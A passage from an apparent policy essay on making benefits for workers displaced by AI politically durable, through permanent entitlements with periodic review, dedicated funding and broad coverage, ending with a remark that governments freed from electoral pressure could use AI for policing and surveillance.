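A new benefit is therefore safer if it has no end date, rises automatically and has its own source of money. The source of money matters even for Social Security. If its main trust fund runs out in 2032 and Congress does nothing, it can legally pay out only what it collects, which would cut pensions by roughly a quarter.

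Permanent rules make mistakes harder to correct. A government could limit this risk by making the right to receive help permanent but reviewing the amounts every few years. The existing amounts would continue unless legislators voted to change them.

The benefit should also cover more people than AI has displaced so far. A scheme only for former receptionists would, like Trade Adjustment Assistance, have few defenders. Wage insurance and health cover that follow people from job to job would give working voters a reason to defend the system.

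None of this would bind a government that no longer had to fear losing an election. If Kulveit and colleagues are right about policing and surveillance, people's incomes could eventually depend on limits to the state's own use of AI, such as rules against tracking protesters or letting machines decide when to use force. Those limits are technology regulation, and a government could fully compensate every displaced worker without adopting any of them.
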